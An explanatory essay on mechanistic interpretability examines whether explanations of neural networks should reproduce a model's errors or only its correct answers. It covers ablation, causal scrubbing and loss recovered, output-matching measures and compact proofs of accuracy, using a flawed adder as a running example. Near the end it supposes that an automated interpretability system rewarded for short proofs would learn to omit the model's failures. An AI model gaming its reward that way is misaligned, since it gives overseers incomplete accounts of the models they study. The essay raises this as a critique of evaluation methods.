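# Reproducing a model's errors versus explaining correct task performance

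## What is an explanation of a model supposed to explain, and what counts as an error?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of a network compute what, and how this produces its outputs. Researchers have judged these explanations by two standards, often without clearly distinguishing them. One standard is how well an explanation matches what the network does, including its mistakes. The other is how well it accounts for the network's correct answers. The two standards are equivalent for a network that never errs, but real networks do err, and the standards can then rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

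### Networks, labels and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine this arithmetic, called weights, are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them many thousands of times to lower the loss, a measure of how poorly the outputs match the labels. A label is the answer that the people running the training or test count as correct.

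For a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2 higher is about 7.4 times as probable. The label in training is the token that came next in the text, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. So the loss depends on how confident the model was as well as on which token it ranked first.

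Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers propose as the part that produces a given behaviour.

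Many of the experiments on circuits use one kind of sentence and one model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The model is long out of date, but much of its appeal is that it is small enough to take apart on a laptop. An example of the sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the expected next word is "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it in *Interpretability in the Wild* partly because a short procedure solves it: collect the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

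Wang and colleagues then proposed a circuit of 26 heads that carries out roughly this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to steer the last group's attention away from "John", and the last group copies the name it still attends to, "Mary", into the output. Their main score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

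### Switching parts off

To check that a circuit performs the task, researchers disable everything outside it and see what the circuit can still do. They do this by ablation, which tests whether a component matters by replacing its activity with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

A small hypothetical network adds two digits without error, and one of its components stores the second digit as a plain number. On 3 + 5, that component holds 5 and the output is 8. Zero ablation sets the component to 0, and the output becomes 3. Mean ablation sets it to its average over all inputs, 4.5, and the output becomes 7.5. Resample ablation copies in its value from another input, such as 7 + 2, and the output becomes 5. Zero ablation has the same effect as changing the second digit to 0, so it doesn't remove the digit. If the network had stored each digit as the digit minus 5, zero ablation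 would have had the same effect as changing the second digit to 5.

Wang and colleagues decided against zero ablation in GPT-2 because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may depend on the usual average level of earlier ones, and the results were noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over sentences that keep the same template but contain three unrelated names. This average removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what all the sentences share, such as that a name should come next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists another option in current use, optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant that raises the model's loss the least.

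The choice of ablation can change whether part of a model appears necessary. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a toy transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries nothing useful except the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the connection appears essential. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things about what the circuit has to do for itself, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit or explanation matches the full model's behaviour, therefore means little unless the score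 and the ablation are specified.

### Two things to explain

Wang and colleagues counted a circuit as faithful if it could perform the task as well as the whole model. When they ablated everything else, their circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This is a sensible test of whether the circuit's heads are mostly sufficient to pick out the right name. It provides little evidence about the sentences where GPT-2 picks the wrong name, because those make up less than 1% of their data and barely affect the average.

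Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argued that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, such as the right answer, because incorrect predictions need interpreting as much as correct ones do, and because labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do. An explanation in which the model reasons soundly to the right answer will convince most readers, but it will be false for the inputs the model got wrong.

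Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that some studies used faithfulness to find the parts of a model that raise performance, others used it to find every part with a measurable effect, good or bad, and many mixed the two aims. *MIB* scores the two aims separately. GPT-2's circuit for the Mary-and-John task shows why one score is not enough, since it includes heads that lower the correct name's logit. An explanation of how GPT-2 behaves has to include these heads, even though they aren't needed to explain how it succeeds. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads might limit the loss when the model is wrong.

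Explaining a model's successes is a good aim. Before testing began, Mueller and colleagues removed every example the model got wrong from the part of their benchmark that looks for particular concepts inside a network. They named explaining failures as a possible extension. The problem arises when someone presents evidence about the successes as evidence about the model's behaviour in general.

### Two ways of being wrong

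A task error is an input on which the model's answer differs from the label set by the evaluators. Finding one requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but evaluators must decide what counts as the model's answer, which can noticeably change the measured accuracy. On a single set of Mary-and-John sentences, Mueller and colleagues scored GPT-2 small at 92% when they allowed any token as the answer, and at 100%, after rounding, when they compared only the names in the sentence. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model write freely on 300 sentences of their own and measured 79.7%. When the model writes freely, "John gave an apple to his" counts as an error, although it is acceptable English.

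A bug, by contrast, is internal behaviour that departs from what the system, or that part of it, is supposed to do. Engineers of dependable computer systems have long defined their terms by what a system is supposed to do. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a system's function as what it is intended to do, and a failure as a departure from correct service, meaning service that implements this function. They say a failure occurs either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not describe the function adequately. Both causes presuppose an intention that somebody could have written down.

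A flawed version of the adding network illustrates the difference between the two notions. It takes two digits from 0 to 9, which makes 100 possible inputs, and it adds 90 of them correctly. On the 10 inputs whose second digit is 9, its answer is one too low. For example, it gives 11 for 3 + 9 but correctly gives 12 for 9 + 3. With ordinary sums as labels, the network makes ten task errors. If its makers instead wanted it to keep score in a game where a 9 in second place counts as 8, the labels would change to match, and the same network with the same weights would make no task errors.

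Errors and bugs also don't have to occur together. If one part of a machine misread the 9 and a later part happened to add the missing 1 back, every sum would be right, but an engineer who knew what the first part was for would still call its behaviour a bug. Identifying a task error requires a label, while identifying a bug requires a claim about what the mechanism is for. It is harder to say whether any measure of an explanation's quality can supply that claim.

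### Three explanations of one machine

Keep ordinary sums as the labels, and consider three rival explanations of the flawed adder.

- A: it adds.
- B: it adds, but reads a second 9 as 8.
- C: it adds, and fails on a random tenth of inputs.

A and B each give an answer for every input, so we can count how often each one matches the machine's answer. A always gives the true sum, so it matches on the 90 inputs where the machine is right and on none of the 10 where it is wrong. B matches on all 100.

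C's failures are independent of the machine's. On each of the 90 inputs the machine gets right, C has a 90% chance of being right, which gives 81 expected agreements. On the 10 inputs the machine gets wrong, C should be wrong about once, and the two agree then only if they give the same wrong number. C's expected number of agreements is therefore about 81, and at most 82.

| Explanation | Correct sums, of 100 | Same answer as the machine, of 100 | Where the machine is right, of 90 | Where the machine is wrong, of 10 |
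|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: it adds | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B: it reads a second 9 as 8 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| C: it fails at random (expected) | 90 | about 81 | 81 | at most 1 |

Explanation A is the most accurate, so ranking the explanations by how well they add would put it first, even though it reproduces none of the machine's errors. C matches the machine worst, but comparing accuracy rates would make it look as good as B, because both are as accurate as the machine.

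The last two columns correspond to two measures that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) defined for circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's task errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. A has 100% correct agreement and 0% error agreement, B has 100% for both, and C has 90% and at most 10%.

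Reporting agreement with the model separately for correct answers and errors matters most when errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues counted 884 errors by GPT-2 small in 100,000 sentences, considering only the two names as possible answers. Explanation A for this task, "it names the indirect object", would agree with the model on 99.1% of the sentences but miss all 884 errors. Measures that compare losses instead of answers, such as loss recovered, need separate consideration.

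Suppose someone has to find out why the adder answered 11 to 3 + 9. Under A the answer should have been 12, so A contains no cause for the error. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about circuits, arguing that finding one that removes a failure is not enough by itself to show why the failure happened. C is worse than useless, because it makes the error look like bad luck and may lead the investigator to look for noise. B directs the investigator to the part that reads the second digit. It also suggests a temporary workaround, entering the larger digit first, which corrects every sum except 9 + 9. Even B needs to be checked against the adder's internal workings, since a machine that read the 9 correctly and then subtracted one would give the same 100 answers.

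Nobody would propose C for a machine this small, but an accuracy figure alone can lead people to propose something similar for a large model. The model Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested was 79.7% accurate, and its errors were concentrated in sentences about one object. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object changing hands was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255.

Models trained to add also fail in patterns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. From their account of its algorithm, they predicted that it would do badly on a rare kind of sum, in which a carry has to pass through several columns, and experiments confirmed this. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reported that the model was 99% accurate and gave 555 + 446 as an example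 of a sum it got wrong, answering 0901 instead of 1001.

They describe the model as using two facts about each column: the last digit of the pair's sum and whether that pair alone produces a carry. This is enough to reconstruct its wrong answer to 555 + 446 digit by digit. The units, 5 + 6, give 1 and a carry. The tens, 5 + 4, give 9, which the carry turns into 0. But 5 + 4 alone produces no carry, so the hundreds stay at 9 and the thousands at 0, giving 0901 instead of 1001. Saying only that the model adds would have been true of 99% of sums, but would have given no one a reason to test this one.

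## Does matching the model's loss require reproducing its mistakes?

The three explanations of the flawed adder were compared answer by answer, but researchers testing explanations of real networks have more often compared losses. They alter the network to keep only the parts that are important according to the explanation, then check whether its average loss stays the same. To pass, the altered network must incur about as much loss from its mistakes as the original does, but it can make them on entirely different inputs.

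### How causal scrubbing works

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the most thorough test of this kind. To make an informal explanation precise, the researcher first draws the network as a graph, with computations as nodes and arrows showing where each result goes. A second, much smaller graph shows the steps the researcher thinks the network performs. The hypothesis consists of the two graphs and a matching that assigns each step to a part of the network. Any part without a step counts as unimportant.

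One of Redwood's test cases was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no bracket closes before it opens. In the simplest hypothesis, two attention heads check the count, a third checks the order, and the output combines their results.

A hypothesis like this implies that many pieces of activity inside the network are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing interchanges them all at once:

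1. Pick a reference input and keep its label. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind in an impossible order, so its label is "unbalanced".
2. For each part that has a step in the hypothesis, find another input that agrees with the reference on whatever that part is supposed to detect, and copy in the part's activity on that input. A counting head can take its activity from "(())", which also has equal counts. The head that checks the order can take its activity from "(((", which also fails on order.
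3. For everything else, copy in activity from an input chosen at random.
4. Score the network's answer against the reference's label. Repeat this for many references and average the losses.

If the hypothesis also covers how a head gets its information, the swapping continues back through the parts that feed the head, as far as the input. In Redwood's test of its most detailed bracket hypothesis, a single run combined activity from up to 51 strings. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same despite these swaps.

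### From a loss to a score

Redwood's team turned the scrubbed network's loss into a percentage, called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − randomized loss) / (model loss − randomized loss)

The randomized loss is the unaltered network's loss when its answers are measured against shuffled labels. A scrubbed network whose answers are unrelated to its inputs therefore scores about 0%, and one with the same loss as the original network scores 100%. The bracket checker had a loss of 0.0003 and a randomized loss of 4.30. Under the most detailed hypothesis, its scrubbed loss was 1.22, which gives a score of 72%.

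The randomized loss is so high because it pairs the network's confident answers with unrelated labels, and confident wrong answers have a high loss. The team chose this baseline over a cautious, uninformed guess because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. In the comments on their own work, they pointed out an awkward consequence of this choice, which is that a program that ignores the string can score well. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. That program would score 87% on the same scale.

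One participant answered that nobody should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification. The team argued that the scrubbed network stays very confident, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, and that simply rescaling its confidence would probably beat the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support. The scrubbed network was right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%.

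Still, the original network was right on 99.99% of these strings, so nearly all of the scrubbed network's errors are ones the original doesn't make, and they come from gaps in the hypothesis. For a less accurate network, a middling score could reflect such gaps, the network's own errors occurring on the wrong inputs, or both. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote a few months after publication that he had been mistaken to think he knew how to interpret these percentages. Later, he still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

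### The right amount of error

The team noted that loss recovered can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and that hypotheses closer to 100% are more consistent with the model. An explanation under which an imperfect model performs perfectly therefore overshoots the 100% target.

This mattered in another of Redwood Research's tests, which studied induction, a small transformer's tendency to continue patterns it has already seen. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes up again, the model tends to predict "B". The researchers selected text where this prediction is often but not always right, and scored the model on the token that actually came next. A good account of induction has to reproduce its effect on the score both when it worsens the model's predictions and when it improves them. Their first, simple account recovered 35%, and a version with several more routes for information recovered 86%.

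The flawed adder shows that an explanation can score over 100% without reproducing any of the model's mistakes. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, the machine's loss is 0.10. When the true sums are shuffled, the machine's answers match them 6.78% of the time on average, so the randomized loss is about 0.932. Explanation A, which always adds correctly, has a loss of 0, so it scores (0 − 0.932) / (0.10 − 0.932), or about 112%.

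| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Machine's ten errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: it adds | 0 | about 112% | 0 |
| B: it reads a second 9 as 8 | 0.10 | 100% | 10 |
| C: it fails at random (expected) | 0.10 | 100% | at most 1 |

The measure does count against A for making too few errors. It cannot separate B from C, because both make the right number.

These figures treat each explanation's own answers as the scrubbed output. Causal scrubbing actually runs only the machine, with swapped activity, which lowers A's score to a perfect 100%. Suppose the hypothesis is that the machine outputs the sum of the two digits. Then the output for 3 + 9 can be swapped with the output for any of the seven pairs that add up to 12. The machine answers 12 for six of those pairs, so the error at 3 + 9 usually disappears. But 9 + 3, which the machine gets right, now has a one-in-seven chance of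 receiving 11, the machine's wrong answer to 3 + 9. Across all 100 inputs, the expected loss is still exactly 0.10, but only about three of the ten errors stay at their original inputs.

The same thing happens with any network, even one that often makes mistakes. If the hypothesis is only that the output is the right answer, scrubbing swaps outputs between inputs that share a label, so the average loss can't change. Redwood's team used this hypothesis to define the top of the bracket checker's scale. A perfect score for such a coarse hypothesis therefore carries no information about how the network works.

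More detailed hypotheses make testable claims about the network's internals. Suppose one component of the adder holds the first digit and another holds the second, storing 9 as 8. Explanation B then implies that the second component's activity can be swapped between inputs ending in 8 and inputs ending in 9. Swapping it leaves the adder's outputs unchanged, including all ten errors, so B scores 100%.

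Another machine could give the same 100 answers but store the 9 correctly, with a separate part that subtracts one from the sum when the original digit is 9. Swaps between 8 and 9 change the number this machine adds. Because the subtracting part is not in B, scrubbing sets its activity using random inputs, so it subtracts one from a tenth of the sums. The scrubbed machine is wrong 18.5% of the time, and B's score falls to about 90%.

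### Why the team compared averages

An alternative is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original's on each input, without using labels. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

Redwood's team considered matching all of the model's behaviour but decided against it, because some of that behaviour may be noise. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet it still gives a particular output for every input. An explanation that had to match all those outputs would have to account for every arbitrary detail of the weights. In a later discussion, a defender of the method added that the thing to be explained is sometimes an average. For example, someone may want to know why a model does well on a set of test questions, to judge whether it will do well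 on different ones. Understanding every random variation in its answers wouldn't help with that.

The team was willing to leave out interference, which arises because networks often store more features than they have neurons, so several features share a neuron and disturb one another. For example, suppose a one-neuron model should compute x² + y² but computes (x + y)² instead. This expands to x² + y² + 2xy, where 2xy is the interference. If x and y are usually zero, they are rarely both non-zero, so the model is usually right. When both are 1, the model gives 4 instead of 2.

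The team would test the hypothesis that x² and y² explain the model's performance and that the interference is unexplained error. Scrubbing therefore replaces each input's interference term with one from a random input. When x and y are both 1, that term is now usually zero, so the answer is usually the correct 2. But an input with x = 1 and y = 0 occasionally receives a nonzero interference term, which changes its answer from 1 to 3 or −1. By the team's account, scrubbing moves the errors away from the examples that suffer from interference, but the average squared error stays the same.

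They regarded this as the desired result. It gives some assurance that the model simply tolerates the interference, because a model that partly corrected for it would need a different explanation. It would be hard to object to this if the aim is to understand the average case. For the single input where the model answered 4, the written explanation is better than the test, because a reader can work out the error by hand from the formula, though the score doesn't measure whether they would get it right.

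The average can also be wrong. Redwood Research acknowledged that drawing two related terms from separate inputs reduces their combined variation, which can make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is. For example, if someone splits the interference term into two equal halves and draws each from a different input, the halves often don't match, and the squared error due to interference drops by half even though the model hasn't changed.

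### A sine, a cosine and errors that cancel

A commenter on the method used a regression example to argue against relying on average loss. Suppose a network is trained until its output closely follows sin(x), then tested on data where every label is 0. Its mean squared error over a full cycle is one half. If a hypothesis turns the scrubbed network into cos(x), the error is still one half, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the scrubbed network computes a different function. The mean squared distance between the two curves is 1, so the scrubbed network's output is further from the original's than the labels are. The commenter proposed favouring hypotheses that have both a low loss and outputs close to the original's.

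The reply was that the right measure depends on what someone wants to explain. Explaining why the network computes a sine requires measuring its distance from a sine. Measuring squared error against the zero labels addresses a different question, why the network does as badly as it does, and a cosine does equally badly. The commenter objected that nobody knows in advance that a real network computes a sine, whereas its outputs are always available for comparison.

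The team also replied that close outputs don't guarantee a correct explanation. A network could compute sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, one of which subtracts from the other two. An explanation that mentions a single sine component would match every output and miss most of the mechanism. GPT-2's circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences has something of this structure, since some of its heads lower the right name's logit. Redwood Research listed a related weakness of causal scrubbing. A model may have parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, and these parts only hurt performance on inputs where it does. A hypothesis that leaves them out exaggerates the rule's contribution, which can hide the fact that it also leaves out parts that help.

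That answer shows that matching outputs isn't enough to establish a mechanism, but it is a weak reason to skip the check. The team accepted that comparing outputs would rule out more false hypotheses. The commenter also recognised that the two approaches converge as the model's loss approaches zero. They differ when the model makes mistakes, which is when the sine and cosine problem matters.

Tests of causal scrubbing on small programs with known workings later produced the same failure in a less contrived form. One program adds a list of four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list. For the list 4, 9, 6, 1, the true total is 20 and the program normally gives 22. If −1 replaces the final 1, the program gives the correct total.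 The opposite swap raises the error from 2 to 4, and half the time the replacement is the same number, so the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so a hypothesis that leaves out one of the program's inputs recovers 100% of the loss.

The people who ran these tests warned that such cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly, because there is room to do better on some inputs and worse on others. They recommended looking at the loss on individual examples, which the method's inventors had already begun to do. In the list example, this reveals the cancellation because the error on a quarter of the lists falls from 2 to 0.

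Comparing losses on individual inputs would also distinguish A from the flawed adder, which gets 3 + 9 wrong where A gets it right. It would not distinguish the adder, which answers 11, from a machine that answers 13, because both answers are equally wrong under this loss. One response to the tests traced the problem to the order of the steps. Measuring each network's distance from the labels and then comparing the distances discards most of the information. Comparing the two networks' outputs on each input before averaging keeps much more of it.

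### Comparing outputs instead

Loss recovered remains in wide use. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) still describes causal scrubbing as a comparison of expected losses. The measure is now used mainly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity at one point in a language model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. To evaluate one, researchers replace the original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the language model still predicts text.

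*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these autoencoders, defines loss recovered with the same formula as Redwood's but uses a different baseline, the loss after zero ablation of the activity. A score of 90% therefore means different things on the two scales. The benchmark treats a good balance between this kind of accuracy and a small number of active features as necessary but not sufficient. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) presents loss recovered as a measure of faithfulness to the original model and explains it as how far the features account for the model's performance, which treats two different standards as one.

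Other papers distinguish preserving a model's behaviour from preserving its performance. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists KL divergence as a measure of the first and cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, as a measure of the second. *C²R* (2026) also reports a score of each kind, and notes that a loss recovered of 1 or more means the reconstruction predicts the text at least as well as the original activity does.

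Loss recovered and KL divergence from the original model can disagree sharply. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the layer that matters most for each prediction. Its loss recovered was 1.03, a small improvement on the language model itself, but its KL divergence from the model was 495, against 109 for a standard autoencoder with a slightly worse loss than the model's. They then retrained the part that writes the features back into the model to bring the outputs closer to the original's. The divergence fell to 98 and loss recovered to 0.99. Ranking the two versions by loss recovered, with higher as better, would favour the first, even though its divergence is about five times as large. Zeng and colleagues argue that the extra divergence reflects sharper predictions rather than damage. That is a reasonable defence of the autoencoder as a predictor, but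 its sharper predictions still differ from the model's.

Some researchers now build explanations to match the model's outputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs around 205 for any one token. They trained the split so that removing any combination of the other pieces would barely change the model's output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. This objective penalizes a set of pieces for correcting one of the model's mistakes, just as it does for introducing a new one.

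The test is also harsher than random swapping, because it searches for the removals that do the most harm. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 25.3 after 160, so the match holds only against a fairly weak search. Bushnaq and colleagues also report ordinary losses. The original model's loss was 2.71, and keeping only the pieces with any estimated importance raised it to 2.94, the loss the model had reached after about 12% of its training.

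Even comparing outputs can miss rare mistakes if the result is a single average. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences. Suppose it gave the wrong name a probability of 60% and the right name 40% in each error, and a replacement swaps those probabilities but matches GPT-2 exactly on every other sentence. The divergence is about 0.08 on each of the 884 sentences and zero on the rest, so the average is about 0.0007. By that average, the replacement is an almost perfect copy, even though it reproduces none of GPT-2's errors.

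## Does proving a model's accuracy require understanding its mistakes?

A good proof of a model's accuracy requires a lot of understanding of the model, but surprisingly little of it has to concern mistakes. A proof looks like a stricter test than an average of whether an explanation accounts for what a model gets wrong, because it has to hold for every input it covers, while an average can hide rare mistakes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small networks to prove that the networks reach a certain accuracy, and judged the explanations by the quality of the proofs.

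### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each theorem gives a lower bound, b, on the model's expected score over a stated distribution of inputs. The theorems could use any score, but Gross and colleagues used accuracy and made every input equally likely. In that case b is a certified bound, meaning that a proof about the model's weights guarantees at least that accuracy.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the model's weights and computes b. The argument, which people work out once on paper, shows that b can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model. The record of this run is by far the longest part of the proof, so the proof's length is taken to be the number of arithmetic operations in the run, excluding any time spent studying the model beforehand.

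A program that outputs 0 as the lower bound on every model's accuracy gives a valid but useless proof. A program can also run the model on every possible input and report the exact accuracy, which takes a very long time but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than this but still tight, meaning that the lower bound b divided by the true accuracy is close to 1.

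A proof of a model's accuracy must account for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing fills these parts with values from random inputs, but the real values could be worse than random ones, so the proof assumes whatever values would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. For example, suppose a machine adds whole numbers and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and an unexplained component shifts the result slightly before rounding. If the proof can show that the shift is never more than 0.2, it can ignore the component. If it can only show that the shift is never more than 0.6, every sum might be wrong, and the certified accuracy is 0 even if the actual shifts are tiny.

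### Finding the largest of four numbers

The main experiment used 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The models work in two steps. The attention head first gives more weight to larger numbers, so that each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. A direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output also exists but has little effect.

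Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows results for three of these strategies, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Share of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 141 trillion) | 0.9992 | 100% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 0.953 | 95% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.702 | 70% |

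The cubic proof relies on attention being a weighted average, which puts the worst cases at the extremes. To certify the sequence 5, 20, 50, 12, its program checks simpler sequences that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 12, and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 20. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original right. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position. It saves far more computation on longer sequences. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof certified 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes.

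The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by using more of the explanation. Because attention falls off quickly as numbers get smaller, the proofs assume the worst about all numbers far enough below the largest instead of checking each one separately. A naive version minimizes two terms separately even though both depend on the same number, so it can combine one term's worst case at one number with the other term's worst case at a different number. Separating out the average of one term mostly avoids this, and raised the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations.

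The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the model. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern based on size, and their bounds tend to be tighter for models in which that pattern is more dominant. The correlation is moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the strategy with the clearest trend. This is some evidence that tightness measures how faithful an explanation is, at least to the mechanism that produces right answers.

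### Where the models go wrong

The explanation identifies one source of error. In the average model, copying works reliably for numbers of about 7 or more, but for smaller numbers the copying step can favour a different output. This matters only when all four numbers are small, which Gross and colleagues estimate is true of roughly 0.01% of sequences.

The average model is wrong on about 0.08% of sequences, or about 13,000. Only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so even if the model got every one of them wrong, over four-fifths of its errors would be on other sequences. The standard deviation of accuracy across models is 0.15 percentage points, almost twice the average error rate, so some models must make many more errors than others.

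Near-ties are a plausible source of the rest. When the two largest numbers differ by 1, the runner-up still gets almost a third as much attention as the largest. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer's logit at least 7 above any other. In a typical worst case, a runner-up 1 below the largest number could raise a wrong answer's logit by about 13, compared with only about 0.3 for a runner-up 4 below. The model still gets most near-ties right, however. This analysis explains which sequences are hard to certify, but it doesn't establish which near-ties the model gets wrong or what it answers instead.

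Some errors may come from parts of the model that the explanation treats as noise. Zero-ablating the position-dependent part of the attention score raised the models' average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The change is tiny compared with the variation between models, but a proof that treats this part as noise doesn't need to establish whether it causes any of the mistakes.

### Writing off the errors

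A certified bound can't exceed a model's true accuracy, so no valid proof can show that a model with errors is perfect. Loss recovered, by contrast, can exceed 100%. Someone who believed that the Max-of-4 models always output the largest number could still prove an accuracy of at most 0.9992. This limit gives some protection against ignoring the models' mistakes altogether.

A proof of a model's accuracy needn't explain the model's mistakes, since it can count those inputs as wrong. The sub-cubic proofs do this on a large scale. When the program can't show that the model succeeds on every case in a group, it counts the sequence it was trying to certify as wrong. In the closely studied model, sequences whose two largest numbers are too close together are counted as wrong. These make up about 6.9% of all sequences, and the model presumably gets most of them right.

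In episode *40* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross described an extreme way to prove a model's accuracy without examining its mistakes. Someone with no understanding of the model can pick out inputs it gets right, run it on only those, and count everything else as wrong. This gives a lower bound on accuracy that rises with each input and equals the true accuracy once every input the model gets right is included.

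The flawed adder's accuracy has a short, tight proof. Suppose again that one component holds the first digit, another holds the second but stores 9 as 8, and the output adds the two. A program checks what the first component holds for all ten digits and what the second holds for 0 to 8. All 19 values are correct, so once the program has also checked the final addition, the 90 sums that use them must be right. The program counts the other ten sums as wrong and certifies that the adder's accuracy is at least 0.90, which is its true accuracy.

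The same proof would work for a machine that answered 13 to 3 + 9, or 500 to every sum with a 9 in second place. According to Explanation B, the machine reads a 9 in second place as an 8. A proof based on B could add a twentieth look-up and derive all ten wrong answers. This would make the proof slightly longer without raising the bound, so including B's account of the errors would make the proof worse on one of the method's two measures and no better on the other.

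This is a problem for one use Gross has in mind. Gross told Filan that proofs could give an automated interpretability system a target it can't meet by cheating. The bound is hard to fake, but a system rewarded for short, tight proofs would learn to leave out the model's failures, because explaining them would make the proof longer without adding to the reward.

Giving more weight to difficult inputs doesn't fix this. Gross said in the same interview that the method adapts easily to other input distributions. But if the distribution contained only sums with a 9 in second place, the flawed adder's true accuracy would be 0, and the output of the useless program that always outputs 0 would match it exactly.

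Proving a bound on loss instead of accuracy requires slightly more understanding of a model's mistakes. In an accuracy proof, giving up on an input adds at most one wrong answer to the count. With a loss based on probabilities, the penalty depends on how confident the model is in the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues note that their sub-cubic proofs would then need to bound the loss on the near-ties they currently give up on. Such a bound shows how badly the model could fail, but the proof still needn't identify the answer the model gives.

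### What other theorems would demand

Proving an upper bound on accuracy requires knowing something about the model's errors, because the proof has to show that the model does fail. To certify that the flawed adder is right at most 90% of the time, a program has to show that the second component holds something other than 9 when the digit is 9, and that nothing later corrects for this. The directions are reversed for loss, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*. An upper bound on loss guarantees good performance, while a lower bound shows that the model must make mistakes.

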